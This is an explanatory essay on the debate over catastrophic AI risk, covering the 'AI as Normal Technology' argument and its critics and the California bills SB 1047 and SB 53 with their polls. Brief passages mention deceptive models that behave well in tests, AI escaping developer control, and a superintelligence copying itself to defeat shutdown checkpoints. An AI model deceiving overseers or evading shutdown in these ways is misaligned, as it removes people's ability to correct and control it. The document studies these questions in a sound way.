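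Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI told to make paperclips would seize the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system so literal-minded would fail long before anyone gave it such power. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, for example, its developers would redesign it. This argument works well against the worry about a literal-minded system but is weaker against the worry about a deceptive one, which would behave well in early tests. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers have an advantage in solving because they can examine a model's internals.

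### A risk they call speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help us find out. They argue that it resembles the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurement settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, and more observation would do little to settle it.

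This is a good reason to fund research, but not to care less in the meantime, because a 2% chance of disaster is equally worth insuring against whatever kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that there is no sound basis for a figure like 2%, because estimates of AI risk rest on no comparable past events and no precise model, and they differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore propose judging a policy by two tests instead of weighing its drawbacks against a probability of disaster. The policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong, and it should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

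Rules that pay for themselves in present benefits pass the first test easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, which leaves a gap in the essay because arguments for precaution are mostly about much worse outcomes. Someone could agree that AI will probably be normal and still give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, as the median researcher did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need ordinary controls to work in the unlikely cases too, so their argument depends mostly on their last premise.

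### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage and recover from it. It opposes nonproliferation, which restricts who may build or hold powerful models. The table gives the paper's main verdicts from 2025 and shows how much each depends on doubts about superintelligence.

| Measure | Verdict | Main reason | Depends on the forecast? |
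|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems | Strengthen | They help whatever AI turns out to be | No |
| Transparency duties for developers, more research on risks | Strengthen | Good policy needs better evidence | No |
| Safety rules for particular sectors, such as aviation | Keep, and extend to new high-stakes uses | Companies otherwise leave others to bear the cost of accidents | No |
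| Better cyber-defences, screening of purchases that could serve to make bioweapons | Strengthen | They also stop attackers who don't use AI | No |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Accept as a limited help | A model often can't tell what a request is for | Hardly |
| Open models, competition, several regulators | Pursue cautiously | They spread power and give defenders good tools | Yes |
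| Licences to build or distribute powerful models | Reject | They are hard to enforce and favour a few companies | Partly |
| Bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download | Reject | They leave everyone reliant on a few models and shut out safety researchers | Partly |
| Removing abilities that serve both attack and defence | Reject | Defenders lose them too | Partly |

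Most of the objections to licensing would still apply if sceptics came to accept the forecast of existential risk. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would be difficult however dangerous the models were. Licensing would also concentrate power. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The objection about freedom would weaken, because it depends on how many reasonable people disagree with the forecast.

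The forecast still matters, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence and that open models might let one loose. If they came to expect superintelligence soon, they would have to weigh that danger against the risks of concentrated power, and they might still reject licensing.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation because they think it would make the risks worse, not just because they expect little benefit from it. Their doubts about the forecast don't spill over to measures whose value doesn't depend on it, which they support. Solution aversion is harder to rule out, because a person who already distrusts central control has a motive to doubt forecasts that seem to call for it. "AI as Normal Technology" says that assumptions, interpretations of evidence and possibly values reinforce one another within a worldview.

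"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. This view makes some regulation more urgent. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A company that quoted the essay against AI regulation in general would be misusing it.

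### Replies, and changes in 2026

In one of the best-known replies, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence, argued that evolution put no pressure on our ancestors to be as good as possible at forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are anywhere near the limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that human ability depends on tools and training, which keep improving, and not on biology. That addresses the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that people with tools are close to the limit, which Narayanan and Kapoor offer only as a hypothesis.

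The two sides also disagree about what evidence would matter. Alexander considers self-improving AI central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems. They say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would count against their view, and they name the speed of adoption as something to watch.

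In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument that AI will affect jobs slowly but rejected the reassurance about safety. He argued that AI's abilities emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee, and that this could justify preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

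Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and said that their case on misuse had always rested on the balance between attack and defence. An AI system that escaped its developers' control surely wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection in the most feared scenarios, where safety depends mainly on control and defences. The guide had already said that readers could accept the economic half of the argument without the safety half.

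On some measures the 2026 essay is milder than the first, although its authors don't present this as a change of mind:

- In 2025 they listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies to reject. In 2026 they call the controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, though not much use for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading.
- In 2025 they said that advances in automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. In 2026 they still point out that such tools have outperformed people for years without special restrictions, but add that AI might upset the balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.
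- They now say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

"AI as Normal Technology" still opposes lasting restrictions. It estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. Governments would have to keep tightening them, and would end up deciding which research people may publish. The paper cites the American controls on encryption software, which would have hampered online banking and commerce if courts and the executive had not eventually rolled them back.

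Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is poor at all three. Even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, where both camps agree, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. If lawmakers can't manage the measures that both camps support, then rejecting those that a president could impose alone may mean getting no new measures at all. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the temptation to rely on presidential power and still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking. That preference depends on how far they trust American government to improve as well as on their view of AI, so someone who shared all their doubts about superintelligence could reasonably disagree.

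Lawmakers can act without settling the dispute. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, considers the same risks under two rival views of AI, as "normal technology" and as "autonomous power". Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews can produce an inconsistent position, but they hope people on both sides can support most resilience measures.

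### Three arguments against talk of existential risk

Most people who object to talk of existential risk make shorter arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three common objections from press interviews and opinion pieces, premise by premise, and rejects all three. The analysis is not from a neutral party, since one of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

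According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. The analysis finds little evidence that the talk causes any of these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives dominated debates about tobacco and energy without talk of extinction. Interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady. The analysis acknowledges some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may not reduce existential risk.

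Even if the distraction argument were sound, it would only be a reason to regulate present harms first, and probably more strictly.

According to the argument from human frailty, the danger comes from failings such as recklessness and malice, which we have good reasons to guard against anyway, so we need not spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. According to the analysis, it is doubtful that human failings explain all of the danger, since researchers working separately could each act sensibly and together create something dangerous. If we call their lack of coordination a failing too, the claim becomes empty, because every technological disaster then results from human failings. We may also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The argument is a reason to spend less on one branch of research, but it supports regulation, since societies usually deal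 with human failings through rules, training and inspections.

The checkpoints argument relies on people refusing to build a superintelligence, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. The analysis's first reply is that a superintelligence could earn money, break into networks and copy itself, so checkpoints after it is built are unreliable. Its second is that earlier checkpoints require people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023. The first reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AI will outclass people working with AI. The second is harder for them to dismiss because it relies only on competition between companies.

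Sceptics who trust that people could stop a dangerous AI at various checkpoints have reason to want safeguards there. The psychologist Steven Pinker's argument even implies a ban, since his remedy for an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. People also change their minds about how reliable the checkpoints are. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.

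### Reasons found in recorded debates

Those three arguments are only a selection. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes a broader sample, using language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. It found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and grouped the optimists' reasoning into 38 distinct reasons. The table shows eight of the most common or most relevant to policy. A "chain" is one line of argument from premises to a conclusion. The last column is inferred from each reason, because the study did not cover policy.

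| Optimists' reason | Chains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | Lower priority for now |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 | Rules for users and uses |
| AI has no evolved drive to dominate | 6 | Less research on AI takeover |
| Advanced AI would protect us from other threats | 6 | Opposition to slowing AI down |
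| Other catastrophic threats are more credible | 5 | Spending on those first |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions | 4 | Opposition to some regulation |
| People can oversee AI and shut it down | 4 | Oversight and shutdown safeguards |
| Rival AIs would keep one another in check | 3 | Opposition to concentrating AI in a few hands |

Few of these reasons are objections to safety measures themselves. Of the 101 chains behind all 38 reasons, only five include the complaint that fears of doom produce harmful regulation. The hope that AI will protect humanity from pandemics or nuclear war may be the more serious obstacle, because anyone who holds it will see each year of delay as harmful. But that is a reason to oppose slowing AI down, and it doesn't apply to accident reporting.

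Koçak and colleagues also compared opposing arguments in pairs to find the disagreements that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and everyone's AI assistant to block attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies that permanent control would require software that never fails. Both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun's reasoning depends on many people having good AI, so it is an argument against restricting who may have it, but not against testing it.

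The counts are only a rough guide. They come from one podcast, whose guests are not a sample of sceptics, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Guests who were asked about extinction may have had opinions on regulation that never came up.

### Doubt as a political tool

The discussion above treats sceptics' arguments as sincere. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, warned that companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as earlier industries had promoted doubt about the harms of tobacco and about global warming. He expected such a campaign to work well because the subject is uncertain and has many sceptics to quote.

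An obvious objection to Baum's warning is that it treats sincere disagreement as strategy. Baum partly anticipated this, since he thought most of the scepticism he saw was honest debate. The comparison with climate change is also imperfect. Campaigners against climate policy had to cast doubt on a broad scientific consensus, whereas AI researchers already disagree about catastrophe, so a similar campaign about AI would need to create less doubt and would be harder for outsiders to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the opponents of California's AI safety bill included self-interested companies as well as scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. Although they are describing their own side, their account fits Baum's warning and the objection to it equally well.

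People on any side of the debate can question others' motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens, who expects much faster change, suspects that "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence for or against the essay's claims.

A company can also use a sincere argument strategically by quoting only half of it. A developer that wants no rules at all could cite Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing and leave out the transparency duties, accident reporting and whistleblower protection they ask for in the same essay. It is therefore better to ask whether a sceptic supports those measures than to guess at motives, because someone can support all of them without believing that superintelligence is coming.

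## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: regulating a disputed risk

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the largest AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill combined duties that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with others that a sceptic might think premature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also written by Wiener.

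### What SB 1047 required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text as amended in August. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only rise with inflation.

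The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

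A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The definition does not mention extinction, and $500 million of damage falls far short of it. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still expect an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Developers chose the details of their protocols, but they had to follow them and publish a redacted copy. The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could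 not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, that is about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill largely spelled out what such care involves. In a letter to Wiener, however, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024)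 had argued that the bill would expose software developers to new liability, because contracts usually protect them from negligence claims over purely economic losses.

### Four objections, and how far each depends on the forecast

Some opponents called the catastrophe speculative. In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models can't learn independently and therefore pose no existential threat. That research is irrelevant to most of the bill's definition, since a model doesn't need to learn independently to help a person plan a cyberattack. Todd O'Boyle, in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, accused legislators of acting on "science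 fiction fantasies". VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do because they underestimated how hard the next steps were.

In a letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained that the bill dealt mostly with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She also argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. That second argument holds even if the danger is real, because requiring tests does little good if the tests don't work. Despite her doubts about catastrophe, she supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

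The most common complaint was probably that SB 1047 would harm open models and small firms. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) made this complaint in an opinion piece for *Fortune* without disputing the danger. She argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, that programmers would not build on a model that someone else could switch off, and that universities depend on open models for teaching and research. Andreessen Horowitz added that the bill's thresholds would soon cover startups and that company officers risked prosecution for perjury over their statements about risk. The firm's funds hold investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI, which gave it a stake in the outcome but doesn't make its argument wrong.

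Both wrote in early August, and amendments later that month addressed some of their objections. Legislators removed the perjury provision and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The main difficulty for open models remained, because a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. If such models really could help to kill thousands of people, many would accept fewer open releases. Lofgren conceded that the risks might justify this precaution but added that current evidence suggested otherwise, so even this practical objection depended partly, for her, on the forecast.

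Andrew Ng wanted legislators to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. In TIME he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that a motor maker can't guarantee that no customer will build a bomb. The analogy works for deepfakes and fake product reviews, because the law can punish the people who make them. It is weaker for mass-casualty weapons, because a terrorist will ignore rules about permitted uses, and weaker still for a model acting without supervision, because there may be no user to punish. Ng's argument therefore depends on some doubt about those cases, which he expressed when he warned Newsom against "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that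 regulation should rest on "science, not science-fiction".

Finally, some opponents wanted to leave the matter to Congress. Lofgren took this position in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as KQED reported. OpenAI argued that a bill about weapons of mass destruction belonged at the federal level because it concerned national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Someone who fears catastrophe can accept this argument, since it is about who should regulate. It is less attractive to someone who expects catastrophe soon, because it means having no rule until Congress acts.

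One of Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objections also depended on the forecast more than it seems to. The firm argued that a state law is invalid if its burden on trade between states exceeds its local benefits, and that the benefits of SB 1047 were "essentially nil". A court that took the danger seriously would value those benefits more highly. The firm's other constitutional argument, that California cannot regulate companies with no connection to the state, does not depend on the forecast.

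NetChoice, O'Boyle and LeCun thus based most of their argument on doubt about catastrophe, Lofgren and Ng based a good part of theirs on it, and Li based none. After the bill was amended, its opponents in Congress acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the way it worked, as they wrote in a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly published by House Science Committee Democrats. Letters and opinion pieces don't show how much each reason mattered to its author, because opponents were trying to persuade a governor, who may find a complaint about startups more convincing than one about science fiction.

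### Sceptics who supported the bill

Doubt about the forecast doesn't reliably lead to opposition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that language models are close to human-level intelligence, but unlike LeCun he supported SB 1047. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, he called the bill modest and wanted legislators to strengthen it. He argued that companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models, and that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford some paperwork. He compared AI to explosives, which also have good and bad uses, and whose manufacture and sale are regulated as well as their use. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he hoped that signing it would make regulating AI seem ordinary and show that regulation doesn't kill the industry.

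None of Marcus's reasons depends on a high probability of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, went further and argued that the bill made most sense for people with moderate fears. Someone who expects AI to suddenly improve itself until it is overwhelmingly powerful would find the bill almost irrelevant, "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". The bill would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step.

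The supporters also included many groups with no particular interest in extinction. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists labour unions, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and a parents' group. It also reports that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and over 7,000 signed a petition. These numbers are large for a technical bill, but California has about 39 million people, and polls seemed to show that most of its voters supported the bill.

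### The polls and their questions

Whether most voters favoured the bill depended on the question pollsters asked. Few voters can have known the bill well, so the pollsters' descriptions of it greatly influenced their answers.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants policies to prevent catastrophe from AI, ran its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. It told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and predicted red tape, departing companies and harm to small and open-source developers. After reading both sides, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

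In August the polling firm Bold Decision found nearly the reverse, with 28% supporting the bill and 46% opposing it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might face enormous fines, in the tens of millions, for ignoring orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question did not mention testing or weapons, or give any reason to support the bill.

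The California Chamber of Commerce defended the wording, telling The American Prospect that it came from the bill's language on penalties. Fines of that size were possible, but under the amended text a small startup would have faced them only after spending more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one.

AIPI then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that in September 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The poll's description of the bill mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. The argument against the bill was that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry.

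| Poll (2024) | Sample | Reasons given for the bill | Reasons given against it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Red tape, departing companies, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | None | Fines on startups, orders from bureaucrats, departing companies | 28% | 46% |
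| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Harm to open-source AI, concentration of power | 62% | 25% |

The 34-point gap in support between August and September is far too large to be a sampling accident. Something other than the wording could have caused it, because the pollsters used different samples in different months and the legislature amended the bill in between. But a third of voters are unlikely to have followed the amendments. The September poll deserves the most weight because an opponent helped to write it, whereas the other results all suited the organisations that published them. Another survey, AIPI's *Poll*, found 65% in favour. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from one of the bill's co-sponsors, reported 80% support nationally and cited an earlier poll with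 77% in California.

These polls contrast a question about safety with one about cost. They don't compare a catastrophic frame with a near-term one, because none of the three questions justified the bill by a harm that people could already see. They show that most voters will accept a catastrophic frame even when they also hear a counterargument. In September even 53% of Republicans supported the bill. AIPI and Ball also gave respondents a longer list of opposing arguments, including one that legislation should concentrate on current harms, and the supporters' side still won by 54% to 28%. When the pollsters named people on each side, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Pelosi against it, the lead shrank to 48% against 33%.

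In the July survey, AIPI asked separately about eight parts of the bill. Support ranged from 53% to 74%, and no more than 13% opposed any one part, although 20% opposed the bill as a whole. AIPI had presented the opponents' case only with the question about the whole bill, which may entirely explain the higher opposition. Some voters may also have disliked the combination more than any of its parts.

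Support was weaker when AIPI asked the same respondents how their representatives should vote. Only 47% wanted them to vote for the bill, and 38% weren't sure. While 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, 47% said it would make no difference. A legislator who read past the headline figure would have had little reason to fear losing votes by opposing the bill.

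### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state Senate, the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for those who cause harm, and said he disagreed with people who see no problem to solve. He also rejected leaving everything to Congress, saying a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act.

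Newsom objected first that the bill picked out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's text supports him, since the agency could never have extended the rules to models that cost less than $100 million. His second objection, close to Ng's, was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted a law based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

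Wiener replied, in a statement on the California State Senate website, that Newsom was accusing the bill of both going too far and not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because cost is only a rough proxy for danger and can catch harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. Wiener answered Newsom better on the evidence, by saying that the companies building these systems acknowledge the risks themselves. The dangers Newsom listed under his second ground, such as poor decisions in sensitive settings, are mostly different from the ones SB 1047 addressed. For example, a model can help someone design a pathogen even if no hospital deploys it.

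Newsom's vocabulary was nevertheless close to the sceptics'. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous month on "specific, known risks", and he wrote of "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks". This gives some support to the idea that lawmakers are more comfortable with visible harms. But his stated objections concerned the bill's design and the evidence for that design, and justifying the bill by pointing to lost jobs would not have answered either objection. He also began the letter by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Perhaps that mattered more to him than any of the three grounds, but the letter is not enough to tell.

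### SB 53: a weaker rule about the same danger

After the veto, Newsom turned to some of the bill's critics for help. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Li and other researchers on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models. The group's report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

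According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, SB 53's main requirements are that large developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report for each model they release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The bill sets no standard that the framework must meet.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
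|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Models above a computing and cost threshold | Companies that train models above a computing threshold, with fuller duties for the large ones |
| The danger it names | "Critical harm": mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for some types | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Explain how the company manages the risk, and keep to its own policy |
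| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that most of the companies concerned were already publishing much of this material, though inconsistently. The bill therefore placed little extra burden on them, which makes it easier for a sceptic to accept. It may also achieve less, since a company with a poor policy complies by publishing and following it.

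The justification changed too. SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent a disaster, so critics could reply that nobody had shown the disaster to be likely. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information that would help to show whether it is. In another analysis, California State Assembly staff quoted a warning that rules based on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped. Lofgren's complaint that the science was immature has less force against a bill like SB 53, because immature science is a reason to collect more information.

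SB 53, like SB 1047, is about catastrophe, and its term "catastrophic risk" is if anything more alarming than SB 1047's "critical harm". Wiener got it passed without presenting it as a law about deepfakes or jobs. Its passage counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe makes AI legislation impossible.

Opposition to SB 53 was milder. Transformer reports that the industry changed its complaints to fit the new text, which no longer placed the same burdens on small developers. The AI company Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, but said after it was amended that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and it endorsed SB 53.

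The bill's success can't be credited to its new justification. Wiener also removed the parts that companies disliked most, Newsom's own advisers had done preparatory work, and legislators had watched AI advance for another year. Any of these could have been enough for the bill to succeed, and California never tried the same bill with two different justifications. The weaker duties were probably the most important change, because so many objections to SB 1047 had been about liability, shutdown and open models.

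### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. In both states, the governor accepted a law about catastrophic risk once it relied mainly on disclosure. New York is not an independent test, however, because Hochul had California's law to copy. Illinois legislators have also taken up the dispute, with SB 315.

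Congress has considered overriding such state laws, and the argument over polls has started again. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the override, surveyed the district of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican congressman who is one of the override's sponsors. It reported that 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. If the question itself used the word "weaken", it steered respondents just as much as the phrase "state bureaucrats" did in 2024, but in the opposite direction.

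## From "safety" to "security": the renamed institutes in London and Washington

While California's legislators kept references to catastrophe in their bills, national governments were removing the word "safety" from the names of their institutions. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute. The later meetings were called the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit (Paris, February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, February 2026).

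The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its title eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so his administration can't have started the trend. Safety was still on the agenda in Seoul, where AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and a later ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website still referred to the "Seoul AI Safety Summit". By the Paris summit, the agenda had changed too. Introducing a report by Shivaram (2025), the presenter on the American broadcaster NPR described the summit as "becoming less and less about safety".

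### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that his subject was "AI opportunity", not safety, the theme of the first summit (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of "ideological bias", and that it would create jobs.

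Vance spent little of the speech on whether catastrophe was likely, and he dismissed several near-term worries too. He said that AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who feared for workers' jobs had missed the point. He treated European rules on misinformation as a way to keep adults from opinions that governments disliked. An advocate in Paris who raised lost jobs or misinformation instead of extinction would have fared no better with him. The harms he did take seriously were predators who target children online and hostile states that use AI for surveillance and censorship.

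The United States did not sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). Britain did not sign either, partly because its government thought the text included too little about national security.

Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from the safety focus of the British and Korean summits. But Vance was offering lighter regulation as well as new language, and a business lobby would have welcomed lighter regulation however he described it.

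### London: a new name and mostly the same work

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, called the change a "reset" and announced a new team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change" and the statement by its chair, Ian Hogarth, that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told the House of Commons that the name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

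The government did rule out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a change on paper, because at the launch in 2023 the previous government had promised to examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of losing control of AI. Hogarth's remark suggests that bias was never central to the work, in which case the institute gave up less than the announcement implied.

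TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the new word as also excluding misinformation and AI's wider effects on society. That overstated the change, because the institute's researchers later led a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025. They found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

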